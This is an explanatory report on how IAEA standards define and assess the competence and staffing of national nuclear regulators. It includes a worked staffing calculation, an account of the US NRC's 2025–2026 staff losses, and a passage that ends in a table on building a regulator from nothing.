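# How the IAEA assesses the competence and staffing of nuclear regulators, and whether AI institutes could be reviewed the same way

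## Background: nuclear regulators, the IAEA and why staff competence matters

A nuclear regulator, or regulatory body, is the national authority (in some countries a set of authorities) that licenses and inspects nuclear and radiation activities and enforces safety rules. Besides power stations, it usually oversees the use of radiation in medicine and industry, the transport of radioactive material and the management of waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization based in Vienna, publishes standards for how regulators should work and staff themselves. It also organizes visits in which regulators from other countries compare a national system with those standards. Each state, not the IAEA, licenses plants and inspects them for safety, so the quality of oversight in a country depends heavily on the people its regulator can hire, train and keep.

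### What a regulator does

Before a company applies to build a power reactor, the regulator needs to have regulations and guides on such subjects as siting, design, radiation doses and emergency plans. The company then writes a safety case, the body of analysis and evidence meant to show that the plant will be safe, and submits it with the application. The safety case might include calculations of what happens to the reactor core if a large cooling pipe breaks.

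The regulator's specialists check this material against the rules and against experience at other plants. If they are satisfied, the regulator authorizes the project by granting a licence, usually with conditions. Inspectors then visit the site to see whether the company is meeting those conditions and whether what it wrote in the safety case is true. Under IAEA requirements, inspectors must have free access at any time, and some visits may be unannounced. If inspectors find a breach, the regulator can enforce the rules by ordering corrections, imposing penalties, or suspending or revoking the licence. The regulator also has to reassess the plant over its lifetime.

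The IAEA's 2018 guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* lists seven core functions of a regulator: rule-making, review, authorization, inspection, enforcement, emergency preparedness, and communication with the public and other interested parties. None of these makes the regulator responsible for running the plant safely. Under Article 9 of the 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, prime responsibility rests with the licence holder, and a regulator's inspections are no substitute for the operator's own checks.

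### Why the regulator has to understand the analysis

*Technical and Scientific Support Organizations as an Independent Layer of Defence-in-Depth* (Uršič, Prošek and Cizelj, 2021) describes licensing as two independent layers of protection. The first is the safety case, which the company and its contractors control. The second is the judgement on that case, which the regulator controls. This second layer adds protection only to the extent that the regulator's staff can catch mistakes the company missed.

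In the example of the broken cooling pipe, a regulator with nobody who can follow the calculation can still confirm that the company has submitted one, in the right format and with the right signatures, but it cannot tell whether the assumptions about water flow or fuel temperature are sound. It can then only believe the company or ask it to explain its own work, and in both cases the company is in effect assessing itself. Legal independence does little to prevent this. The IAEA therefore treats competence as an aspect of independence, alongside freedom from political pressure and secure funding, and holds that a regulator's independent decision making "depends greatly on the competence of its staff". The same guide states that staff should have grades and salaries that support their authority when they deal with operators.

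Qualified regulatory staff are scarce. In 2013 the IAEA's *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* attributed the shortage to retirements, a decline in nuclear higher education and competition from other employers. Countries starting or expanding nuclear programmes were also drawing on the same pool of experienced staff. Building competence is hardest for embarking states, meaning countries preparing their first nuclear power programme. According to the IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*, a country generally takes 10 to 15 years, even under optimum conditions, to go from first considering nuclear power to operating its first plant, and building competence takes up a considerable part of that time. The IAEA accepts that a new regulator may rely heavily on outside support at first, but expects it to become more self-sufficient as it matures.

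### Buying in expertise

Small countries keep buying expertise long after the early years. A regulator that oversees a single power plant may need an expert on earthquakes or the ageing of steel only once every few years, and cannot easily keep one busy in between. Larger regulators also buy help when work arrives unexpectedly or they want a second opinion.

Regulators often get expert analysis from an outside body called a technical support organization. Unlike a consultant hired for one job, it maintains its expertise over the long term, and the regulator or the government recognizes it in that role. In *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018), the IAEA also applies the term to specialist units inside a regulator. Of the 17 organizations it collected data on, 13 were external, three were internal and one was unclassified. Uršič and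 colleagues report that the United States, Canada and Japan keep this support in-house, while Belgium, Germany and South Korea use external bodies. Research helps these organizations maintain their expertise and is often a large part of their work. France's IRSN, for example, spent about 39% of its 2019 budget on research.

Slovenia, which has one nuclear power plant, at Krško, shows both the appeal and the main hazard of using outside experts. The country gave six institutes the role of technical support organization in 1980, seven years before it formally established its regulator. Since a change in the law in 2002, the regulator has accredited organizations that apply and meet its criteria, and by 2021 there were 17. Every application to change the plant's licence must include an independent safety assessment by one of them. But the licensee chooses the assessor, pays it, and controls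 the scope and schedule of the work. Uršič and colleagues warn that this might compromise the assessor's independence and credibility. If the regulator has doubts about an assessment, it can demand another opinion or order one directly.

The three researchers have a stake in the matter because they work at the Jožef Stefan Institute, one of the original six, whose assessment work began to shrink after 2002. They also judge their own institute to be independent, citing its core funding from the national research agency and its disclosure of key terms of its contracts with the licensee. But their worry about the Slovenian arrangement has independent support, since the IAEA lists a financial tie between an outside expert and the nuclear industry as a typical source of conflicts of interest.

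A regulator that buys analysis still needs experts of its own. It has to be what the IAEA calls an "intelligent customer", an organization that knows enough to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys. In practice, somebody on the staff must notice a problem, decide whether it needs outside help, write a sensible brief, and understand the answer well enough to accept or reject it. Under the IAEA's guide, a regulator should also have at least enough capable staff to operate the regulatory system when outside experts are not immediately available, and it remains fully responsible for any decision it bases on their advice.

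### Competence and the graded approach

The IAEA defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes (KSAs) a person needs to do a particular job. Knowledge is familiarity with a subject, both practical and theoretical. A skill is a learned capacity to perform a task to a specified standard. Attitudes include the values, opinions and ways of thinking that allow someone to do the job as well as they can.

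An inspector at the reactor, for instance, needs to know how the emergency pumps work and what the licence requires of them. She needs the skill to read a maintenance log and question a shift supervisor about it. She also needs to be willing to keep asking when the first answer is smooth but incomplete. The IAEA concedes that direct instruction alone cannot teach such attitudes, because they come partly from the organization's culture. Counting engineering degrees is therefore not enough to measure competence. Competence also depends on the job. The same inspector may be fully competent to inspect the pumps but have a gap when her employer moves her to reviewing software. The IAEA has a method and software called SARCoN for finding such gaps.

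How much competence a regulator needs depends on what it regulates. Under the graded approach, a regulator matches its effort to the risk, so a power reactor gets far more scrutiny than a small radiation source in a laboratory. The same applies to staffing. A country with a few hospitals using radiation does not need the regulatory workforce of a country with fifty reactors, so no single headcount would suit both.

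### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, gives the agency the aim of enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and the authority to set safety standards. The standards programme began in 1958. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, each state decides how to use them. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes them as not binding on states. Many states have written them into national regulations, and Britain has used them as a benchmark when reviewing its own safety principles.

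Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a binding treaty, obliges each party to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", but it sets no number for what is adequate. The parties submit national reports and comment on one another's at review meetings every three years, as the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) explains. No international inspectorate checks compliance. The convention's preamble reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. The IAEA therefore cannot order a government to hire more inspectors, and it cannot close a plant it considers badly supervised.

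The IAEA weapons inspections reported in the news belong to safeguards, a separate field from nuclear safety. Under safeguards agreements with individual states, IAEA inspectors verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from declared peaceful uses to weapons, as Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear Organizations* sets out. At a reactor, a safeguards inspector checks whether all the fuel that the state declared is still there, while the national regulator checks whether the emergency pumps work. A plant can therefore pass every safeguards inspection and still be dangerous to live beside. Nuclear security, which concerns theft and sabotage, is a third field with its own guidance.

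### The ranks of IAEA documents

IAEA safety publications carry different weight, and their wording usually shows how much. The Safety Fundamentals are the top level of the Safety Standards Series and set out the basic objective and principles. Under those principles, a state should have a regulator that is established in law, independent, fully resourced and technically competent.

Safety Requirements set conditions based on the principles and use the word "shall". The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) is one of these documents and includes Requirement 18, on employing enough qualified and competent staff. Safety Guides, such as the 2018 guide on staffing, recommend ways to meet the requirements and use "should". A regulator may use other methods if they achieve an equivalent level of safety.

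In these documents, "shall" marks what a state has to do to meet the standard, but a state that has not adopted the standard breaks no law by falling short of it. The documents' authority comes mostly from the way the IAEA produces them, which gives governments' own officials a chance to shape the text. IAEA staff and consultants prepare a draft, committees of experts nominated by member states review it, all member states can comment, and a commission of senior officials from national authorities endorses the result.

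Safety Reports and technical documents (TECDOCs) are not part of the series. They offer methods and worked examples, and they are not binding. In *Managing Regulatory Body Competence*, a Safety Report, the only mandatory statements are those quoted from the IAEA's Safety Requirements. The rest is expert opinion, based partly on a 2010 questionnaire answered by 20 regulators. The IAEA says in its TECDOC on support organizations that the views are the contributors' responsibility and do not necessarily represent its own. Most of the detailed advice on how to define and map competence is non-binding in this way, so a regulator can reject the IAEA's method and still meet the requirement to have enough competent people.

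### Standards, self-assessment and peer review

The IAEA cannot enforce the standards, so they take effect mainly through comparison. A regulator begins with self-assessment, comparing its rules, staff and practices with the IAEA's requirements to find where it falls short. Its managers know the organization better than any visitor could, but they have reasons to judge it leniently and may not see a weakness they have worked around for years. In a type of peer review called an IRRS mission, senior regulators from other countries make the same comparison and can test the regulator's own conclusions. The IAEA recommends regular peer reviews and suggests publishing the results as one way for a regulator to account to its government and public. The state decides whether to act on the findings.

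## What IAEA standards require of a regulator's staff

Self-assessors and visiting reviewers both need rules to compare a regulator's staff with. The most binding but vaguest rule is in a treaty, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The IAEA's Safety Requirements add some detail and its Safety Guide on staffing adds much more, but neither has the treaty's legal force.

### The treaty obligation

The first part of Article 8 of the convention obliges each party to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and people "to fulfil its assigned responsibilities". What is adequate depends on the work, so a regulator reviewing an application for a new reactor needs more resources than one that only inspects an old plant. The second part obliges each party to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This separation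 also protects individual staff, because an engineer whose next promotion depends on a ministry that wants the reactor built has a reason to be lenient with the applicant.

The convention applies only to land-based civil nuclear power plants and related facilities on the same sites, so Article 8 does not cover the staff who oversee hospitals, research reactors or industrial radiation sources. Article 11 requires each party to take steps to ensure that its power plants have "sufficient numbers of qualified staff with appropriate education, training and retraining", but no article sets a matching requirement for the regulator's own staff.

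The drafters chose this generality. The preamble describes the convention as a commitment to fundamental safety principles rather than detailed standards. Enforcement is also weak. A party that doubts whether a neighbour's regulator has enough competent staff can question the neighbour's national report at a review meeting. If the two disagree about what Article 8 means, Article 29 obliges them only to consult each other at a meeting of the parties. The parties debate national reports confidentially and publish a summary that they adopt by consensus.

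### Duties of the government and of the regulator

The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, usually known as GSR Part 1, divides responsibility for staffing between the government and the regulator. Under Requirement 3, the government must provide the regulator with the competence and resources it needs to meet its legal obligations. Under the broader Requirement 11, the government must provide for building and maintaining the competence of everyone with responsibilities for safety, including operators and suppliers of expert advice as well as the regulator. If no university in a country teaches nuclear engineering, for example, the government has to arrange training with other states or international organizations.

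Requirement 18 falls on the regulator. It must employ "a sufficient number of qualified and competent staff", in proportion to the nature and number of the facilities and activities it regulates. The requirement contains no ratio or minimum, so each regulator has to work out its own headcount. Three paragraphs of GSR Part 1 then set out what it must have in place:

- Paragraph 4.11 requires a human resources plan that states how many staff the regulator needs and the essential knowledge, skills and abilities they must have to perform all its functions.
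- Paragraph 4.12 requires the plan to cover recruitment and, where relevant, rotation between posts. It must also include a strategy to compensate for the departure of qualified staff.
- Paragraph 4.13 requires a process for developing and maintaining competence, including a training programme that rests on an analysis of the competence and skills the regulator needs.

Paragraph 4.13 requires the regulator to establish what its tasks demand before it designs the training, so sending staff on whatever courses are available does not meet the requirement. The programme must cover the regulator's own procedures for assessing applications, inspecting and enforcing, as well as the technology. An engineer who joins from a reactor manufacturer may be an expert on emergency pumps but not know how to write an enforcement order.

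Because these duties are divided between the government and the regulator, the regulator may not be able to fix a staff shortage itself. Under the IAEA's 2018 staffing guide, the government may set the regulator's overall budget, but the guide recommends that the regulator decide how to distribute the money. If a finance ministry freezes hiring, the regulator can fall short of Requirement 18, and only the government can correct that.

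### Qualifications, pay and independence

Most of the detail is in Section 6 of the 2018 guide, GSG-12. The guide recommends that most technical staff have an appropriate academic degree, and also specialized training or professional experience in their own area of work. A regulator could therefore still employ, for example, a former shift supervisor who knows a plant thoroughly but never went to university.

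According to the IAEA, established regulators can generally recruit people with the right degrees and years of relevant experience, but they are unlikely to find people who already know how to regulate unless they hire from another regulator. The guide therefore expects every recruit to need some training. New staff should do limited tasks under supervision until they have finished their initial training and someone has evaluated their performance, so filling a vacancy does not immediately give a regulator another person who can inspect a reactor alone.

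The guide bases its recommendation on grades and salaries on the view that a regulator's effectiveness depends partly on its staff's status compared with that of the people they deal with in industry. It gives no figure for how close regulators' pay should come to industry's. A separate list covers what the regulator should address to attract and keep staff, including pensions, professional development and the location of the office. The list also includes "post retirement opportunities", which could undermine independence, since a retired inspector's most obvious clients are the companies she used to inspect. Advising the regulator itself would be safer, and the guide names recent retirees as a useful source of such advice.

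Staff should have no interest in activities that might conflict with their regulatory work. This is harder to apply to recruits, because the guide recommends that inspectors of major facilities have relevant work experience, preferably at similar facilities, and most people with that experience work for the companies the regulator oversees. In a country with one power plant, they may all have had the same employer. Under the IAEA's recommendations, the regulator can still hire them, but it should keep them out of roles that might compromise its independence and have a process for identifying and dealing with conflicts of interest. A recruit from the plant might start by writing regulations before inspecting former colleagues. A very small regulator, though, may have no one else to inspect the plant in the meantime.

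### What different staff must be able to do

The guide sets out the abilities staff should have for each of the regulator's functions. Specialists who review safety cases should be able to reach independent judgements. They need a good working knowledge of the rules, a strong understanding of how the facility works, and experience with the techniques and tools of safety assessment. For the broken cooling pipe, that would mean knowing the computer codes that model such an accident well enough to see where the results depend on the company's assumptions.

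Inspectors work mainly at the site, where they interview people, watch activities and examine records. They should be able to find breaches of the rules in a log book and discuss safety with the plant's staff and contractors. They should also know the plant's safety case, especially the important safety systems and the limits for safe operation. One reason the IAEA gives is that inspectors who know these things gain the respect of the people they inspect.

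Inspectors also need to work without direct supervision and avoid getting drawn into the company's decisions. Suppose a shift supervisor asks an inspector whether it is all right to restart a repaired pump. If the inspector says yes, the company can later present the decision as partly the regulator's, and the inspector will find it hard to criticize.

Other jobs call for different mixtures of skills. Licensing staff have to understand the results of a technical review and may have to lead a public consultation. Enforcement staff have to judge whether the company's proposed remedy is good enough. A unit that writes regulations should have access to legal experts and to people with experience of enforcement and of the regulated activity.

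The guide lets the regulator decide the mix of most disciplines, but it recommends employing specialists in human and organizational factors, meaning the ways people's limits, working conditions and managers' decisions affect safety. When a plant keeps missing maintenance deadlines, such a specialist might ask whether fatigue or a reorganization is the cause. Inspectors, trainers, some managers and the staff who study operating experience should also know something of the subject.

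### Keeping competence when people leave

Paragraph 4.12 of GSR Part 1 requires a strategy for handling staff departures, and the 2018 guide describes what one might contain. The regulator should be able to cope with retirements and unexpected losses, and as its workforce ages it should pay particular attention to successors for key managers and senior technical staff. It should also have a programme for capturing what departing staff know, for which the IAEA suggests methods such as interviews and questionnaires.

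Some of that knowledge is already in the files, such as the reasons for a licence condition, but some is tacit, such as a veteran inspector's sense of which of a plant's explanations need further questioning. A departure interview can recover some of the tacit knowledge. A successor who works beside the veteran for a year will probably learn more, but the regulator has to pay both of them during that time.

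The regulator should repeat its analysis of competence needs periodically and after substantial changes. New technology or a plant's move from operation to decommissioning may call for different skills. The analysis should cover the whole organization, each unit and each employee. The IAEA offers a model that sorts the competences into four groups. Training is the most common way to fill the gaps. The guide warns that short-term needs often put managers under pressure to cut or delay it, and that training alone cannot ensure competence. Staff also need work experience, mentoring and refresher courses.

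### The limits on relying on outside experts

A regulator may buy almost any kind of advice from universities, engineering firms, foreign regulators or a dedicated technical support organization. But it should not delegate responsibility for its core functions, and it should remain an "intelligent customer". The IAEA defines this term in a footnote, and footnotes are not an integral part of its standards. An appendix to the 2018 guide, however, has the same status as the main text, and it describes the abilities an intelligent customer needs, from spotting a problem to evaluating the finished advice.

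The guide recommends that the regulator supervise the experts fairly closely. The regulator should set the objective, scope and schedule, have regular contact with the experts, and approve any dealings they have with the licensee. Its own staff should supervise those dealings, so that nobody at the plant mistakes an expert's remark for an order. The staff should also avoid steering the experts towards a convenient answer. Afterwards the regulator should evaluate the work and keep records that let an auditor trace the advice, including how the regulator dealt with differences of professional opinion.

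The guide recommends that outside experts be at least as well qualified and experienced as the regulator's staff on similar tasks, and regulators often hire them because they know more. The staff then have to judge work that they could not have done themselves, a difficulty the guide does not fully resolve. They can still check whether the experts answered the question, whether the assumptions fit the actual plant, and whether the conclusions follow from the results. If doubt remains, they can seek a second opinion. Someone with no background in the subject could do little of this, so a regulator that has to judge such work needs some in-house knowledge of every field in which it buys advice, though not a leading specialist in each.

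The guide separately recommends that staff be able to operate the regulatory system when outside experts are not *immediately* available. This is much less demanding than self-sufficiency. A regulator can lack an earthquake specialist and still meet the recommendation, as long as its staff can keep inspecting and licensing while it looks for one. In an emergency there may be no time to look, and the guide calls for the regulator to be ready for its assigned role at all times, if necessary by taking people off routine work. It does not specify how many days or weeks the staff should be able to manage alone.

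### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA is revising several related standards, but the staffing rules appear stable. It proposes revisions in a planning form called a document preparation profile. The IAEA's November *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a full revision of the requirements for power plant design, and its June *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes revising those for emergency preparedness. The IAEA's draft of its revised licensing guide (2025) still cites the 2016 edition of GSR Part 1 as the source of the requirements on regulators.

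The IAEA's catalogue page for the 2018 staffing guide lists no successor. The guide's main predecessor, *Organization and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Nuclear Facilities* (2002), remained in place for 16 years. The 2018 guide also replaced a 2013 guide on external experts and parts of a 2004 guide on radiation sources. New design requirements could change what a regulator's specialists need to know, even if the wording of the staffing rules stays the same.

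### How much a peer reviewer can check

A peer reviewer can check compliance with some of these rules far more easily than with others. Some rules require a document, which the regulator can hand over. Others require a process, which leaves evidence over time. The rest require a result, such as having enough competent people, and there may be no single piece of evidence that shows the regulator has achieved it.

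| What the rule requires | Source and wording | Kind | What a peer reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan with staff numbers and essential skills | GSR Part 1, 4.11 ("shall") | Document | The plan, and how it compares with staff in post |
| A strategy for replacing leavers | GSR Part 1, 4.12 ("shall") | Document | The strategy, and how long recent vacancies lasted |
| Competence development, with training that follows an analysis of needs | GSR Part 1, 4.13 ("shall") | Process | Dated analyses and individual training records |
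| Identifying conflicts of interest | 2018 guide ("should") | Process | Declarations, and cases in which managers acted on them |
| Adequate competence and human resources | Convention, Article 8 (treaty duty) | Result | National reports and indirect signs |
| A sufficient number of competent staff | GSR Part 1, Requirement 18 ("shall") | Result | Vacancies, overdue inspections, samples of work |
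| Ability to judge outside advice | 2018 guide ("should") | Result | One decision, traced from brief to verdict |
| Ability to operate without immediate outside help | 2018 guide ("should") | Result | What staff did when an expert was unavailable |

The plan under paragraph 4.11 has to state how many staff the regulator needs, so a peer reviewer can find a shortage without working out independently how large the regulator ought to be. If the plan calls for 80 staff and 52 are in post, the regulator is 28 short by its own figures. But the regulator sets the number itself. Managers who know that the ministry will pay for only 55 posts can write a plan for 55, which cuts the gap to three without any hiring. A reviewer therefore has to ask how the managers arrived at the number.

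A regulator's processes for managing competence take longer to check. In its 2013 report on competence, the IAEA recommends making competence management part of a regulator's management system, partly because such a system is transparent and auditable. The 2018 guide lists records that a regulator might keep, among them competence requirements for each task, individual development plans and training records. A reviewer can use these to follow one inspector from the discovery of a gap in her competence to the course meant to fill it, and then to her next performance review. Two competence analyses from different years that reflect real changes at the plants are better evidence than a well-written procedure. The guide's list is only illustrative, so a missing record does not prove that the work wasn't done.

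Rules about results are the hardest to verify, and they include the two with the most authority, Article 8 and Requirement 18. Neither has a threshold. Vacancies and overdue inspections are useful signs of inadequate staffing, but a backlog can also come from badly prepared applications or an unusually busy year. The IAEA recommends using "sound judgement" to assess competence across a whole regulator, with metrics as an aid.

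Samples of actual work are probably the best evidence of staff competence. A reviewer could accompany an inspector to a plant, or pick one decision that relied on outside advice and ask the responsible staff why they accepted it. If they can only repeat the contractor's summary, the regulator is not an intelligent customer, even if its records are complete. This takes time, and the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognize a poor answer.

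A review that checked only documents could fail a competent regulator or pass an incompetent one. A regulator with six excellent specialists and no written plan breaches paragraph 4.11, although it may have all the staff its few facilities require. A larger regulator with complete plans and training records would pass even if nobody there could follow the cooling-pipe calculation.

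## How a regulator works out how many staff it needs

Requirement 18 does not set a number of staff, so each regulator has to work out its own from the factors the IAEA names.

### Why there is no standard number

According to the IAEA's 2018 staffing guide, the number of staff a regulator needs depends on the types and numbers of facilities it oversees, its regulatory approach, the law, and its use of outside experts. For example, a regulator that inspects every important safety system each year needs more inspectors than one that samples a few and relies on the company's records for the rest. The law may also give a regulator jobs, such as examining control-room operators or licensing nuclear exports, that another country gives to a different authority.

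Staffing needs also depend on how the regulator is organized. A large regulator may have some staff who only inspect, while in a small one the same engineer may inspect a plant one week and review a safety case the next. The guide also allows a regulator to borrow specialists from other units to write regulations, so it doesn't necessarily need a permanent team for that.

The IAEA's 2013 report on competence leaves headcount to the judgement of senior managers. The 2018 guide recommends that they identify the tasks the regulator has to perform and the competences these require, then use the results to determine the workload and the resources needed. It does not explain how to turn the workload into a number of people.

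### The workload calculation

In *Regulatory Body Staffing Estimation*, de la Fuente Puch, Pacheco Jiménez and colleagues (2022) propose a simple method for regulators of radiation sources. They work for nuclear and radiation authorities in five Latin American countries and for the IAEA, and developed the method in an IAEA technical cooperation project. A regulator estimates the person-days all its functions need each year, then divides the total by the number of days one person works in a year. The total has two parts: work that grows with the number of radiation sources in the country, and all other work.

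The same arithmetic works for reactors, and in hours as well as days:

**staff needed = (number of tasks a year × hours per task, added up over all tasks) ÷ productive hours per person**

Productive hours are those left after leave, sickness and training. A regulator also has to allow for staff leaving, because little work gets done while a post is vacant or a newcomer is learning. Emergencies do not happen every day, so under the 2018 guide a regulator should give emergency duties to people who have routine jobs, which reduces the need for extra staff. Exercises and duty rotas still take up time, and a real emergency would delay other work.

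### A worked example

The figures in this example are imaginary. A regulator oversees two power reactors and 300 hospitals and companies that use radiation sources. The hours per task include preparation, travel and report writing.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor inspections | 60 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Reviews of changes to reactor licences | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
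| Inspections of hospitals and companies | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Licences for hospitals and companies | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Emergency exercises and duty rota | | | 1,500 |
| Rule-making, enforcement, communication, management and administration | | | 15,000 |
| **Total** | | | **45,000** |

A year has about 260 weekdays. Leave, public holidays and sickness take 40 of them and training takes 20, which leaves 200 days of 7.5 hours, or 1,500 productive hours per person. A regulator with 45,000 hours of work a year therefore needs 30 people (45,000 divided by 1,500).

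Now suppose that a tenth of the staff leave each year, and that each vacated post is unproductive for 12 months while the regulator recruits and trains a replacement. Only nine posts in ten are productive at any time, so the regulator needs 30 ÷ 0.9 = 33.3 posts, which rounds up to 34. The next table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed.

| Change | Total hours | Posts needed |
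|---|---|---|
| None | 45,000 | 34 |
| Reactor inspections double to 120 a year | 54,000 | 40 |
| Outside experts do half the reviews of licence changes | 40,500 | 30 |
| Each review of a licence change takes 600 hours | 51,000 | 38 |
| Replacing a leaver takes 18 months | 45,000 | 36 |

The outside experts take over 15 reviews of 400 hours each, which is 6,000 hours or four people's work. The regulator's own staff still spend 100 hours on each of those reviews, writing the brief, supervising the experts and judging the result. That takes 1,500 hours, or one person's work, so outsourcing saves the regulator the work of three people. It could save the work of a fourth only by accepting the reports unread, and it would then no longer be an intelligent customer.

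The 18-month case is realistic because new apprentices at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) train for that long before taking up a regular post, as a manager explained at the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026).

The hours per task are probably the weakest input. An established regulator can take them from old timesheets, while a new one has to guess or borrow another country's figures. De la Fuente Puch and colleagues note that the person-days a regulator needs also vary with its staff's education and training, so a regulator staffed mostly by beginners needs more people for the same tasks.

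### What a yearly average hides

A regulator needs more staff at some times than at others, especially when deadlines are short. Suppose, again with imaginary figures, that reviewing an application to build a reactor takes 60,000 hours, or 40 person-years. Spread over four years, the review occupies 10 people. If the regulator has to finish in 18 months, it needs 27. The NRC, for example, works to 12- and 18-month schedules for licensing reviews under an executive order of May 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. A regulator that hired 27 reviewers for one application might have little work for many of them afterwards. IRDP's *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support*, guidance for countries setting up a nuclear regulator, therefore suggests using a technical support organization in busy periods such as licence reviews and construction inspection.

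A total also doesn't show which skills the regulator needs. If questions about earthquakes take 300 hours a year, they fill a fifth of a full-time specialist's job. A small regulator that hires a full-time specialist for each such subject will have far more than 34 people. A regulator can also fill all 34 posts and still lack someone who understands reactor software.

Departures are also hard to predict. In its budget document of April 2026, the NRC projected that 346 employees would leave and 186 would join during the fiscal year from October 2025 to September 2026. The projection combined departures already known in December with averages from earlier years. By the end of June, with three months of the fiscal year remaining, 357 had already left and only 72 had joined, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

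### The US regulator after its staff losses

The NRC measures its workforce in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 paid for 2,802. It requested 2,606 for 2027, which is 7% less than in 2026 and 18% less than in 2018. But in mid-2026 it expected to use only about 2,453 that fiscal year. Even the smaller 2027 budget would pay for more people than that, so money is not currently the main limit on the NRC's size.

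The more immediate problem is that people left much faster than the agency replaced them. Between January 2025 and 19 April 2026, 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined, not counting the inspector general's office. About two-thirds of those who left retired. The 510 include 112 people who agreed to leave at a later date under a deferred resignation programme. A hiring freeze, with exemptions for critical posts, lasted until January 2026. At the May briefing, the NRC's head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, said many of those who left had deep knowledge, and the loss of senior leaders had put "tremendous pressure on teams and supervisors".

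The gap between departures and hires has since narrowed. From April to June 2026 the NRC hired 55 people and lost 68, and it expected 30 new apprentices in July. The apprentices will not immediately make up for the people who retired. Pay makes experienced staff harder to keep. The NRC reports that it often recruits well at entry level and invests heavily in training, then struggles to keep people as their value to private employers nears its peak.

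Whether the remaining staff are enough depends on the workload, and the evidence on that conflicts. The NRC's 2027 request would cut 40 full-time equivalents from reactor oversight by "baselining and streamlining" inspections under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law partly intended to make licensing and inspection more efficient. It would cut another 30 from licensing, partly because the NRC expects fewer applications from existing plants, but add 14 for a growing number of licence renewals. The agency is mostly reducing the number of tasks and the hours each one takes. Entering smaller numbers will always lower the calculated staffing need, but the calculation doesn't show whether the shorter inspections still find faults.

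In May 2026 several NRC commissioners told senators they were concerned about losing so many staff while the workload kept rising, as Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports. Six months earlier, the Trump administration had said the agency would have to grow to license the reactors the administration wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). The cut in the 2027 request is hard to reconcile with that statement.

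Unfinished work would be better evidence than either the forecasts or the worries. The NRC did not complete some of its planned reactor inspections in 2025, but it attributes this to the government shutdown that began on 1 October. It also plans its inspection hours around a "nominal" number of checks, which is higher than the minimum needed to complete the programme, so it can miss its planned hours and still do the required inspections. A reviewer would need to know whether managers had used the nominal number or the minimum to work out staffing.

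### Why staff-to-reactor ratios mislead

It is tempting to skip all this and divide a regulator's staff by its country's reactors. The NRC expects to oversee 95 operating power reactors in fiscal year 2027, and its budget request for that year yields at least four ratios:

| Staff counted | Full-time equivalents | Per power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,606 | 27.4 |
| Reactor, materials and waste programmes, without central support or the inspector general | 2,001 | 21.1 |
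| Operating reactors programme | 1,276 | 13.4 |
| Inspection of operating power reactors | 280 | 2.9 |

The highest ratio is more than nine times the lowest, although all four describe one agency in one year. The first includes 306 full-time equivalents for new reactors, which are not among the 95, and 419 for nuclear materials and waste. Even the operating reactors programme covers 29 other facilities, such as research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes, and uses 40 full-time equivalents to examine and license reactor operators. A regulator without these duties would look thinly staffed next to the NRC even if it inspected its reactors just as thoroughly.

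Reliance on outside experts distorts comparisons between countries even more. At least some technical experts count as the regulator's staff where technical support is in-house, as in the United States, but not where it is external, as in Germany. Slovenia is an extreme case because the licensee pays for the independent assessments, so the assessors' work appears in neither the regulator's headcount nor its budget. Dividing the regulator's staff by the country's one reactor would therefore leave out much of the reactor's safety assessment.

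The variety of reactors also affects how many staff a regulator needs. In France one company runs all the power reactors, which belong to a few standard series, so a single review of a design change can cover many of them. The United States has many operators and a wider mix of designs. In 2027 the NRC plans to assign the equivalent of 43 full-time staff to 11 applications to renew reactor licences, each for a different plant, and to the related hearings and guidance.

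Finally, the ratio of staff to reactors falls as a country adds reactors, because some of the work stays the same however many there are. The imaginary regulator above has 34 posts for two reactors, or 17 each. If the country had four reactors and the reactor work doubled, the total would rise to 66,000 hours and the regulator would need 49 posts, or about 12 per reactor, to oversee each reactor as thoroughly as before. A reviewer who took 12 as the international norm would conclude that the smaller regulator was overstaffed.

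Ratios are more useful for tracking one regulator over time, as long as its duties and use of contractors stay roughly constant. If the number of inspection staff per reactor falls by a third in two years, somebody should ask which inspections have stopped.

### Building a regulator from nothing

An embarking state has no past timesheets and at first no reactor to inspect, and it has to plan for work that will change completely over more than a decade. The IAEA's 2013 report adapts its advice on competence to such states, using three phases from the 2012 edition of the agency's guide on safety infrastructure. The average durations in the report add up to 11 to 20 years, so the IAEA's figure of 10 to 15 years for optimum conditions is not a cautious estimate.

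| Phase | Average length | What the country is doing | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 years | Deciding whether to have nuclear power | Little that is specific to reactors; the government or future operator makes a first survey of sites |
| 2 | 3–7 years | Preparing to invite bids for a plant | Capable managers, legal staff and rule-writers, and specialists who can judge the site |
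| 3 | 7–10 years | Licensing, building and preparing to run the plant | Reviewers in many technical fields, then construction inspectors, then a full staff before commissioning starts |

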